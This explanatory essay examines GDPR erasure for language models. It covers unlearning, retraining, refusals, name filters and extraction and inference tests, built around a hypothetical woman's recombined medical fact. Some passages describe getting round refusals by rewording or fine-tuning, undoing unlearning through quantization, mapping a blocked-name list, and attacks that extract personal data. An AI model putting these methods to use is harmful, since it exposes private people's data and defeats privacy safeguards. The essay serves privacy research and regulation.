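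Ruth could meet this standard with a certificate from wherever she did train. O'Toole would find it harder to document that he has no other daughters. But there is less reason to put the burden of proof on people when a model invented the claim. Google was linking to articles whose publisher might have been right, while nobody vouches for the statement about Vienna. The GDPR also makes controllers responsible for showing that their data is accurate.

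The ruling also covered small photographs of the managers, which Google displayed without the articles. The Court said that a search engine must judge such pictures by what they convey without their original text. By the same reasoning, a company should judge the sentence about the transplant by what a reader learns from it, even if the original pages were harmless.

Even a clear error may be impossible to correct precisely. In April 2024 NOYB complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date and couldn't block it without blocking other information about the person. A year earlier, Italy's regulator had ordered OpenAI to let people have false data corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased.

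### Why erasing one page may change nothing

With only the original three pages in the training data, one deletion would be enough. But suppose there are three more.

| Page | What it says |
|---|---|
| A. Hall's staff page | Ruth Aldermoor is the hall's piano tuner |
| B. Newspaper report | The hall's piano tuner ran with fellow patients from the Thursday clinic |
| C. Hospital's page | The Thursday clinic sees only people with transplanted kidneys |
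| D. Death notice for Ruth's mother | She leaves two children, Declan and Ruth Aldermoor |
| E. Kidney charity's page | Declan Aldermoor gave his sister one of his kidneys |
| F. Music magazine | The hall's piano tuner is back at work after a kidney transplant |

A model can now reach the fact in three ways: from A, B and C together, from D and E, or from A and F. Ruth would probably start by asking the company to remove the newspaper report, but this would leave two routes open. No single deletion closes all three. Removing A closes two, more than any other page, but D and E still reveal the transplant. Of the 15 possible pairs of pages, only A with D and A with E close every route. If the company wants to keep A, it has to remove three pages: F, either B or C, and either D or E.

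Ruth has good reason to want to keep A, because the page brings her work. A may also be harder to remove than it looks. If three listings sites have copied it, the solution that removes A now takes five deletions, while the one that keeps A still takes three.

The example assumes that the model makes every join it can, which real models don't. Suppose it uses the first route in 10% of its answers, the second in 20% and the third in 30%, independently. It would then mention the transplant in about half of its answers, and deleting the newspaper report would reduce that only to 44%. If a developer tested each page by training a model without it, most of the pages would seem to matter little, even though together they cause the whole disclosure.

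The developer wouldn't have a table like this one. It would have to find every route by searching trillions of words, including pages that never mention Ruth. Some of the pages, such as the hospital's, aren't hers to erase. The charity's page is Declan's story as well as hers, and he may want people to read it.

### Dropping pages and retraining

The cheapest remedy is to leave certain pages out of the next training run. This doesn't change the model now in use, or copies of its weights that other people have downloaded. Training a new model may also take longer than the month the company has to respond, so the company would need another measure in the meantime. Ruth may also have to check that the company leaves the pages out of every later model. The GDPR lets companies refuse excessively repetitive requests, but it would be unfair to count a request about a new model as a repetition.

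Removing a whole subject from the training data can be quite effective. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such material. However, they could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so a developer who removed Ruth's pages would also have to consider what the chatbot finds on the web. A text about pathogens is also much easier to recognize than a medical fact in the words "Thursday clinic".

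The developer could instead delete the pages and retrain the current model from scratch. This removes their influence completely, but the cost is out of proportion to one complaint. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Researchers have proposed dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one, but the combined system tends to be less accurate. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, a regulator can order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully if a milder order would not be enough. A regulator is more likely to do this over thousands of violations than over a single sentence about one person.

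Even perfect retraining wouldn't guarantee what Ruth wants. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They distinguish information that a developer can point to in the training data from latent information, which a model can derive from patterns in the data. Removing the first kind doesn't reliably remove the second. They also distinguish removing information from a model from suppressing it in the model's outputs. A model that wasn't trained on a page can still produce its content, because other pages imply it or the user supplies it. A company can also suppress an answer without changing the model's weights. Recombined personal data is latent information in their sense, so deleting pages makes the suppression Ruth wants more likely but doesn't ensure it.

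### Unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to achieve the effect of retraining with a small fraction of the computation. A simple version trains the existing model to make certain text less probable, while continuing to train it on other text so that it keeps its general abilities.

The developer first has to choose what the model should unlearn. If the developer chooses the newspaper report, the other routes to the fact remain. If the developer chooses the fact itself, somebody has to write "Ruth Aldermoor has had a kidney transplant" into a file, probably in several wordings, which creates the record that didn't exist before.

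Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested a similar problem in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They taught models facts about invented families, along with biographical details, then tried to make the models unlearn one fact so thoroughly that nobody could deduce it from the facts that remained. To forget that two people are siblings, for example, a model may also have to forget who one of their parents is. The methods they tried either left the fact deducible or destroyed many unrelated facts. Declan's kidney donation raises the same problem, because the model would have to forget either the donation or that he and Ruth are brother and sister.

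Unlearned facts also tend to come back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest, which could not be worked out from the facts used in retraining. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way to bring facts back, which is to round a model's weights, as is often done to run it on cheaper hardware. Models that had kept about 21% of the unwanted knowledge after unlearning had 83% of it after rounding to four bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that the rounding undid much of the change.

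*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee, Foote and colleagues, reports a more encouraging result. They made a model unlearn something, then used its answers to train a copy whose weights they had partly scrambled. The copy learned the model's visible behavior but not its hidden knowledge. In their tests, this was about as robust as retraining without the data and needed 60% to 80% of the computation. That is still far too much computation for individual requests, but a developer might do it once or twice a year for a large batch of them. However, the researchers removed broad abilities such as arithmetic, and a single fact about one woman may be harder to isolate.

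### Refusals and blocked names

A developer can also train the model to refuse questions about the health, addresses or finances of private people. The developer shows it many such questions, each with a polite refusal, until it refuses similar questions it hasn't seen. This training suits recombined facts better than deleting pages does, because the refusal depends on the subject of the question and can work however the model would have arrived at the answer.

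Refusals are also fragile. A user may get around them by rewording the question or asking which Galway piano tuner has had a transplant, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can train them away. A refusal can also reveal private information. If the chatbot says it knows nothing about the health of most piano tuners but declines to discuss Ruth's, a stranger will conclude that she has a medical condition. To prevent this, the chatbot would have to decline in the same way for everybody, including people who don't exist.

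A filter that blocks names is cruder. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose the crime. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, an American law professor. Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT was soon able to write it again. The company seems to have blocked the other names in response to complaints.

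The filter didn't change the model, and programmers who used OpenAI's models through its paid interface could still get answers containing the names. In ChatGPT, the filter applied to everyone named David Faber, so a teacher with a student of that name would have had trouble using the chatbot to sort a class list. Users also showed that they could stop ChatGPT from processing a web page by hiding a blocked name in it.

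For Ruth, a filter like this would block the answer when it names her, however the model arrived at it. It would also stop the chatbot from recommending her to someone who needs a piano tuned, and it might block answers about someone with a similar name. It wouldn't block an answer that called her "the woman who looks after the hall's three grand pianos".

The company would also have to keep a list of people who asked it to forget them. Marketing firms keep similar lists of people who don't want their letters, because a firm that deleted every trace of a person might later buy the same address again. Outsiders can't normally read those lists, but ChatGPT users worked out part of OpenAI's by typing names and seeing which ones produced an error. A narrower entry such as "Ruth Aldermoor, kidney" would do less harm to her business and to her namesake, but anyone who obtained the list would learn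 her secret.

A filter could instead screen answers for health information about named private people, much as the *Russmedia* judgment requires marketplaces to screen advertisements. It would need no list, but it would sometimes interrupt a user who wants advice about his mother's diabetes, and it would need a way to determine who counts as a private person.

### Whether regulators accept blocking

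If a model contains no personal data, as Hamburg's regulator holds, a reliable output filter gives people everything the right to erasure could require. Regulators who think the weights can contain personal data have more difficulty accepting a filter as erasure. The EDPB's opinion lists output filters, and techniques that remove or suppress data after training, among the measures that can reduce harm to people, but it doesn't treat suppression as the same as erasure.

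France's regulator gave more practical advice in February 2025. It prefers retraining where the effort isn't disproportionate, and otherwise accepts filters that the company has shown to be effective. It also recommends filters that recognize types of personal data rather than a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. This is sensible given what happened with ChatGPT, although such filters can recognize an email address much more easily than a medical fact in an ordinary sentence.

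The Digital Omnibus would write blocking into the GDPR, but only for sensitive data. It would create an exception for sensitive data that remains in training sets or models despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. The June 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), requires a developer that finds such data to erase it without undue delay. If erasure is "technically impossible or requires manifestly disproportionate effort", the developer must effectively protect the data from being used to produce outputs or reaching third parties. The draft's example is a case where the developer would have to re-engineer the model. Removing a fact from the weights often requires this, so blocking would probably be the usual outcome.

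A February text from the Council of the EU had allowed an exception to erasure if it would take "disproportionate effort", so the June draft made erasure harder to avoid. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced its October position. According to KIberblick's summary, that position requires companies to delete the data and lets them block it only if deletion is technically impossible. The rule is much stricter if effort is no longer an excuse, but a short summary could easily have omitted an exception for effort. The European data protection authorities welcomed the exception in principle, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

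The exception may not cover Ruth's transplant, because the June draft refers to sensitive data that a model has memorized, and the model in her case may have memorized only fragments. The developer would then have no sensitive data to erase, but the answer would still reveal her health, and the developer would need some other exception to justify it. The draft also excludes from the exception any sensitive data that an AI system acquires directly, or that someone gives it, while it is in use. A chatbot that found the three pages by web search therefore couldn't rely on the exception.

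Where it does apply, the developer would have to document why it couldn't erase the data and show that its protections work. It would also need to have tried to keep sensitive data out, for example by filtering text during collection, though a conscientious developer could still collect the newspaper report.

A separate article would cover phone numbers, jobs and other ordinary data, and would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, calls that legal basis rather shaky currently. NOYB's *AI* (2026) argues that the new article would make AI companies' interests prevail automatically. That seems too strong, since KIberblick reports that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned.

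NOYB has a better point about the right to object. The Commission proposed an unconditional right, which would have let Ruth object without giving a reason. The Council's version refers to the existing right, which NOYB points out applies anyway, so Ruth would still have to justify her objection.

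## What extraction tests measure and what they miss

If a company tells Ruth that it has removed or blocked the sentence about her transplant, the usual check, an extraction test, wouldn't show whether that is true. The model would have passed the test before the company did anything, because no training page contains the sentence.

### How an extraction test works

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues established the method in 2021 with *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes its two steps. Carlini's team first had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, partly by continuing snippets from the web. They then ranked the outputs by how likely each was to come from the training data. One clue is that the model assigns a text high probability, but it also does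 this for repetitive text. One of the rankings therefore compared the model's probability for a text with how far a standard compression program could shrink it. The attack recovered hundreds of training passages.

Carlini and colleagues also proposed a way to tell worrying cases from harmless ones. They called a string "k-eidetic memorized" if the model can output it and it appears in at most k training documents. A phone number that appears on one page is more worrying than a software license that appears on 10,000. The measure is of little use for a sentence that appears in no training document.

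Most later tests prompt a model with part of a passage from its training data, typically 50 tokens, and check whether its output matches the next 50. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most probable next token, so one try per passage is enough, and the score is the percentage of passages the model completes.

### Repeated tries

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a single try can miss text that a model produces only occasionally. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure by Hayes and colleagues that allows for this. The tester chooses a number of tries and a minimum probability, and a passage counts as extractable if the probability that the model produces it at least once in that many tries meets the minimum.

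The arithmetic is simple. If one sample yields the target with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a probability of p = 0.01 of producing a passage on each independent try, the probability that it produces the passage at least once in n = 100 tries is 0.63. It takes 299 tries to reach 0.95. A tester who always takes the most probable token could give the same passage a score of zero.

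The formula works for facts as well as wording. If a chatbot mentions Ruth's transplant in 1% of its answers about her, and 100 strangers each ask about her once, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them learns about it. But the tester has to recognize the fact however the chatbot phrases it. Hayes and colleagues have a looser version of their measure that accepts outputs within a set distance of the training passage. That doesn't help here, because no training passage mentions the transplant.

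A model can memorize text that is too improbable to extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, would generate each 50-token stretch of *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data. They did the same for a newer book by the same author, which was not. Apart from quotations of older text, nothing in the newer book reached a probability of 10⁻²¹, so they counted stretches above that threshold as memorized. These made up 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But at that threshold, a 95% chance of generating the text requires about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second.

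Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, the extractable share of the novel falls to 12.3%.

### Matches that the prompt gives away

A match is weak evidence of memorization if the prompt contains most of the answer. In an extreme case, a chatbot that follows the instruction "repeat after me" will reproduce any text, whether or not it was in the training data. The same problem can arise in more serious tests. Cooper and colleagues tried a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model output a chosen sentence. It worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

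Running the same test on unseen text exposes such cases. It also shows that longer matches are rarer but much stronger evidence of memorization. In the Wikipedia test, many ten-token matches could have occurred because the text was predictable. But OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of passages from its training period and only 0.04% of newer ones.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem with email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. The researchers gave three models with up to 13 billion weights the 100 tokens that came before each address or number in the training data. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The researchers also measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt, using the longest run of characters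 the two had in common. On average, this run covered 90% of an email address the model got right and 50% of one it got wrong. For phone numbers, the figures were 85% and 18%. For many of the phone numbers the model got right, the prompt contained a similar number, such as a fax number, that differed by only a digit or two.

When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts that contained less than half of the answer, the success rate was close to zero. Prompts that gave a person's name produced the right email address about six times in 10,000, and the right phone number less than once in 10,000. Some successes involved people who weren't in the training data, because a model can often build an address from a first name, a surname and a common pattern.

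They conclude that earlier studies overstated how much contact information models memorize. That is convincing for the models they tested, though these are small and old. The finding is less informative about how people are affected, because a stranger who gets Ruth's correct email address can write to her whether the model memorized the address or built it from her name.

Their control also detects only shared characters. The phrases "Thursday clinic" and "kidney transplant" share almost none, so a prompt that included the newspaper report would count as nearly free of clues, even though the report supplies much of the answer.

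### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

Testers also differ in how much they assume an attacker already knows. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues defined three tasks that vary this assumption. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on human rights judgments, emails from the energy company Enron and reviews of health care providers. The table gives results for names in the judgments, using GPT-2 Large.

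| Task | What the attacker starts with | Success without protection | Success with differential privacy (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: find any names from the training text | Access to the model | 23% of the names | 3% |
| Reconstruction: fill in a missing name | A training sentence with the name blanked out | 18% | 1% |
| Inference: choose the missing name from a list | The same sentence and about 100 candidates | 70% | 8% |

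An attacker who extracts names doesn't know which ones came from the judgments. Only 30% of the names that the unprotected model wrote did. In the inference task, the attack on the protected model still did better than guessing, which would succeed about 1% of the time, so that model still revealed some information.

As an early form of control, Lukas and colleagues excluded every name that GPT-2 could already produce before they fine-tuned it on the private data, since that data couldn't have been the source. This avoids counting celebrities' names as leaks, but it can also hide a real leak. If the private data included the criminal conviction of an unknown man in Ohio called Jim Carrey, the test would ignore him because GPT-2 could already produce the actor's name.

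"Inference" here means recovering a name that appeared in a particular training sentence, whereas inferred data in general may never have been written down anywhere. None of the three tasks would detect Ruth's transplant, because nobody wrote a sentence linking her to it, so a tester has no word to blank out. The newspaper report wouldn't help either, since it never named her. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that they counted each leaked item separately and that an attacker could combine several to learn more.

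### An audit of 1,000 answers

An extraction test checks whether an output matches training text, but Ruth would want to know whether the output is true of her. Sorting outputs by both criteria gives four groups.

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 1,000 questions about private people who have agreed to take part, and gets the following results. The numbers are invented.

| | True of the person now | Outdated, false or refused |
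|---|---|---|
| **Matches training text** | 40, such as the sentence about the three grand pianos | 10, such as a former address |
| **Doesn't match** | 110, such as Ruth's transplant or her Catholic upbringing | 840, such as her training in Vienna, or a refusal |

The extraction score is 5%, because 50 answers, including the ten outdated ones, match training text. But 150 answers, or 15%, are true. The 5% is correct, but a developer who published only that figure would leave out 110 of the 150 true statements.

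However, the 15% overstates how much the model learned about these people, because some answers can be guessed from names, places and jobs. The tester therefore puts the same questions to a control model trained without any data about them. Suppose it gets 60 of the 110 unmatched statements right and none of the 40 matched ones. That leaves 50 unmatched and 40 matched, so 90 answers, or 9%, depend on data about the person.

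Each figure is useful for a different purpose:

| Figure | What it measures | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Copying of training text | Memorization, including evidence that a model contains personal data |
| 15% | True statements a stranger could obtain | Exposure in practice, and part of what the GDPR covers |
| 9% | True statements that depend on the person's data | The counterfactual test behind differential privacy |

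The counterfactual test doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. Strictly, the ten outdated answers also count if the control model wouldn't give them, which brings the figure to 10%. Any false statement that the person's data had made more likely would count too. The 9% is also the best of the three figures for deciding whether a model contains personal data, if regulators want to exclude lucky guesses.

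The GDPR's definition of personal data includes false statements about real people, so it covers more than any of these figures do. To apply it, the tester would have to divide the 840 into false statements and refusals. The false statements and the ten outdated answers are also the ones that matter for the rule on accuracy.

No figure in the table measures contextual integrity, because each counts welcome answers, such as the sentence about the pianos, together with unwelcome ones. To measure it, the audit would have to record who was asking, what kind of information the answer contained and on what terms people had shared it.

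### What researchers and developers measure

Mireshghallah and Li classed 48.4% of privacy papers as work on training data leakage and 43.6% as work on the direct exposure of users' chats, for example when a company has a security breach. Together the two make up 92%. Papers on gathering scattered details about a person made up 0.2%, or about three papers.

The 92% includes work other than extraction tests. The first category also includes differential privacy, unlearning and some attacks that infer personal attributes. Much of the second is about methods that avoid collecting data in one place, such as running a model on the user's own device. The survey covered eight conferences on machine learning, language processing and computer security, so it left out law journals and specialist privacy conferences.

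The researchers used GPT-4.1 to sort the papers and found it right on 96% of a sample of 50. It put only 0.2% of the papers under gathering scattered details. The 4% error rate is 20 times that share, so the exact figure is unreliable, but an error rate of that size couldn't hide a large share of papers on the subject.

This emphasis matters because how well a model has memorized a text doesn't reliably predict whether questions can draw out the information in it. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding from Sander and colleagues. The *Hubble* models trained on paraphrased biographies, for example, could give personal details without having memorized any one version.

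Zhao and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, measured both things in one experiment. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more about invented patients, each with a made-up drug such as "Mabsartinib". They inserted these 100 records between one and 64 times and fine-tuned two models on the combined data. In one test, they gave a model the record up to the drug's name, as an extraction test would. In the other, they asked the model which drug beginning with M the patient had been prescribed. Both times they measured the probability the model assigned to the right name, and they ran the same tests on a model that had not been trained on the records.

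In one of the two models, the two measures were closely correlated (0.84). An extraction test may therefore be decent for comparing training methods when a single record states the whole fact. It is less useful for deciding whether a model can answer a question about a particular patient. The experiment also didn't test whether a model could join facts from separate records.

It also shows the danger of looking only for standard identifiers. An automatic filter replaced names, addresses and phone numbers in the records but left in the invented drugs. When a record appeared many times, models trained on the filtered text predicted the drug about as well as models trained on the originals.

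Developers' own reports mostly use the narrower approach. Cooper and colleagues describe discoverable extraction as the standard metric in reports on new models, citing the 2024 reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini. Google's 2025 report on its open Gemma 3 models adds an automatic scan for personal information. The scan found none, but it covered only outputs that matched training text. In the invented audit, it would have covered 50 answers and left out the 110 true ones that didn't match.

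### The tests on the European Board's list

The EDPB's 2024 opinion has a broader list for developers who say that their model is anonymous. It tells regulators to look for structured tests against these attacks, among others:

- attribute and membership inference, which try to work out a person's characteristics or whether their data was in the training set
- exfiltration, or getting data out of the model without permission
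- regurgitation of training data
- model inversion, which works backward from a model's outputs to the data behind them
- reconstruction of training records

Regulators should also consider how often and how thoroughly the developer tested, and whether anyone audited the design, for example by reviewing the code. The developer's records should include who ran each test, when, how and with what result. If a regulator can't confirm from this evidence that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. A model that anybody can download may need tougher tests than one that only a company's employees can use.

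A developer can't assume that one good result covers the whole list. Al Sahili and colleagues cite work showing that the texts most vulnerable to membership inference aren't necessarily the easiest to extract. The Board similarly warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covered.

An attribute inference test could reveal Ruth's transplant if the tester thought to ask about it. But the list doesn't include joining facts from several documents, and it sets no minimum number of people or questions. Test results are also usually averages, while the Board wants the chance of obtaining personal data to be insignificant for every individual. In the invented audit, the rate would be 9% whether the 90 answers that depend on personal data were about 90 different people or all about the same person.

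### Tests that start from the person

The easiest alternative is an audit by name, like Staufer and Morehouse's but with closely matched control people. It works even when the tester can't see the training data.

This approach needs a lot of questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 30% of the participants' details right. When the tester swaps in other people's names and scores the answers against the same details, it gets 26% right. The four-point difference may reflect real knowledge, but with 100 questions in each group it could easily be chance. The tester would need roughly 2,000 questions in each group to detect a difference that small reliably.

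A model trained without the person's data is a better control, because it shows directly what the data changed. Lukas et al. and Zhao et al. could use one because they were fine-tuning small models. A commercial developer can't retrain a large model for every participant, but it could plant invented people in the data before training. To test for recombination, it could split each planted fact across three documents, as Ruth's is split, and later ask the model questions that require all three.

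Benchmarks based on contextual integrity test whether a model passes information to the right people. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gives models stored facts about an invented user and has them write messages for that user. For example, a message to a financial adviser should mention the user's income but not his high blood pressure, and a message to his doctor should do the reverse. The benchmark has ten users, with an average of 147 facts and 45 tasks each. Another language model identifies which facts each message reveals, so a paraphrase counts as well as a quotation.

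The researchers ran every task five times. The second column below gives the percentage of facts that a model revealed at least once where they didn't belong, counting only facts that were unsuitable for at least one task. The third column gives the percentage of necessary facts that the model included.

| Model | Revealed inappropriately | Included when needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
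| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The third column is necessary because a model could get a perfect privacy score by writing nothing. GPT-4o revealed the least information that it should have withheld, but it also left out the most that it should have included. Instructions to protect privacy didn't solve this, because models tended to respond by sharing everything or nothing.

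Repeated tries also matter, because a small chance of a mistake in each message adds up over months of use. GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each of the 40 tasks five times, the figure rose to 25.1%.

All these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The benchmark also doesn't measure recombination from training data, since the model is given every fact in the prompt. It does resemble the case in which a chatbot remembers what Ruth's neighbor typed in March and has to decide whether to use it in June. Other benchmarks apply the same theory to health privacy law, artificial conversations or agents that browse the web.

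### Truth, consent and disputed norms

These alternatives have problems that extraction tests avoid. The first is that the tester has to find out what is true. A tester can look up a politician's birthday, but usually only Ruth, her doctors and a few friends know about her kidney. To score the chatbot's answer, the tester has to ask her and write down what she says. An audit of 1,000 people's medical conditions would create a file that a thief might want.

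Under the GDPR, a tester who records health information will also often need the person's explicit consent. People who agree are likely to be less worried about privacy than those who refuse, and people hiding from a violent former partner may have the most to lose from taking part. Typing Ruth's name and "kidney transplant" into a commercial chatbot also discloses both to the company, which may use the conversation for training. A safer test would ask an open question and compare the answer with her details on the tester's own computer.

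Testing with invented people avoids these problems, and developers can plant as many of them in the training data as they like. But these tests can't measure how much a chatbot reveals about the real residents of Galway.

Contextual integrity adds the problem that people disagree about norms. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 decide which facts belonged in which message. It answered ten times in each of three roles, as someone very protective of privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if all the answers agreed. This removes many arguable cases, which are the ones where a developer most needs guidance. They also tested GPT-5 itself, so its score may have benefited from being measured against its own labels. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's objection also applies, because agreement between three simulated attitudes to privacy doesn't establish a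 social norm.

### Why extraction tests are worth keeping

A developer running an extraction test already has the right answers in its training data, so it can check millions of passages automatically, without asking anyone to reveal a medical condition or judging what is appropriate to tell a stranger. It can also repeat the same test on every new model.

A long match with the training data is strong evidence of memorization when similar text the model never saw produces almost no long matches. If a chatbot recites a private email, the company can't plausibly call it a lucky guess. Extraction tests also suit passwords and access keys, which do harm only if the model gets every character right. They are especially important when a company fine-tunes a model on private records, as the attacks by Lukas and colleagues showed.

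A low score is much weaker evidence. Cooper and colleagues stress that a model may still have memorized a text that fails their test, and that another prompt could reveal it. Developers could avoid some confusion by calling the result "the share of tested passages that the model reproduced" rather than a measure of privacy risk.

To handle Ruth's request, the company could run an extraction test on the three pages to see whether the model still reproduces their text. It would also have to test whether the chatbot still reveals the transplant by asking about her in many ways, including questions that describe the piano tuner without naming her, with web search on and off. If none of 300 independent answers mentioned the transplant, the company could be about 95% confident that the chatbot reveals it in less than 1% of answers to questions like those.
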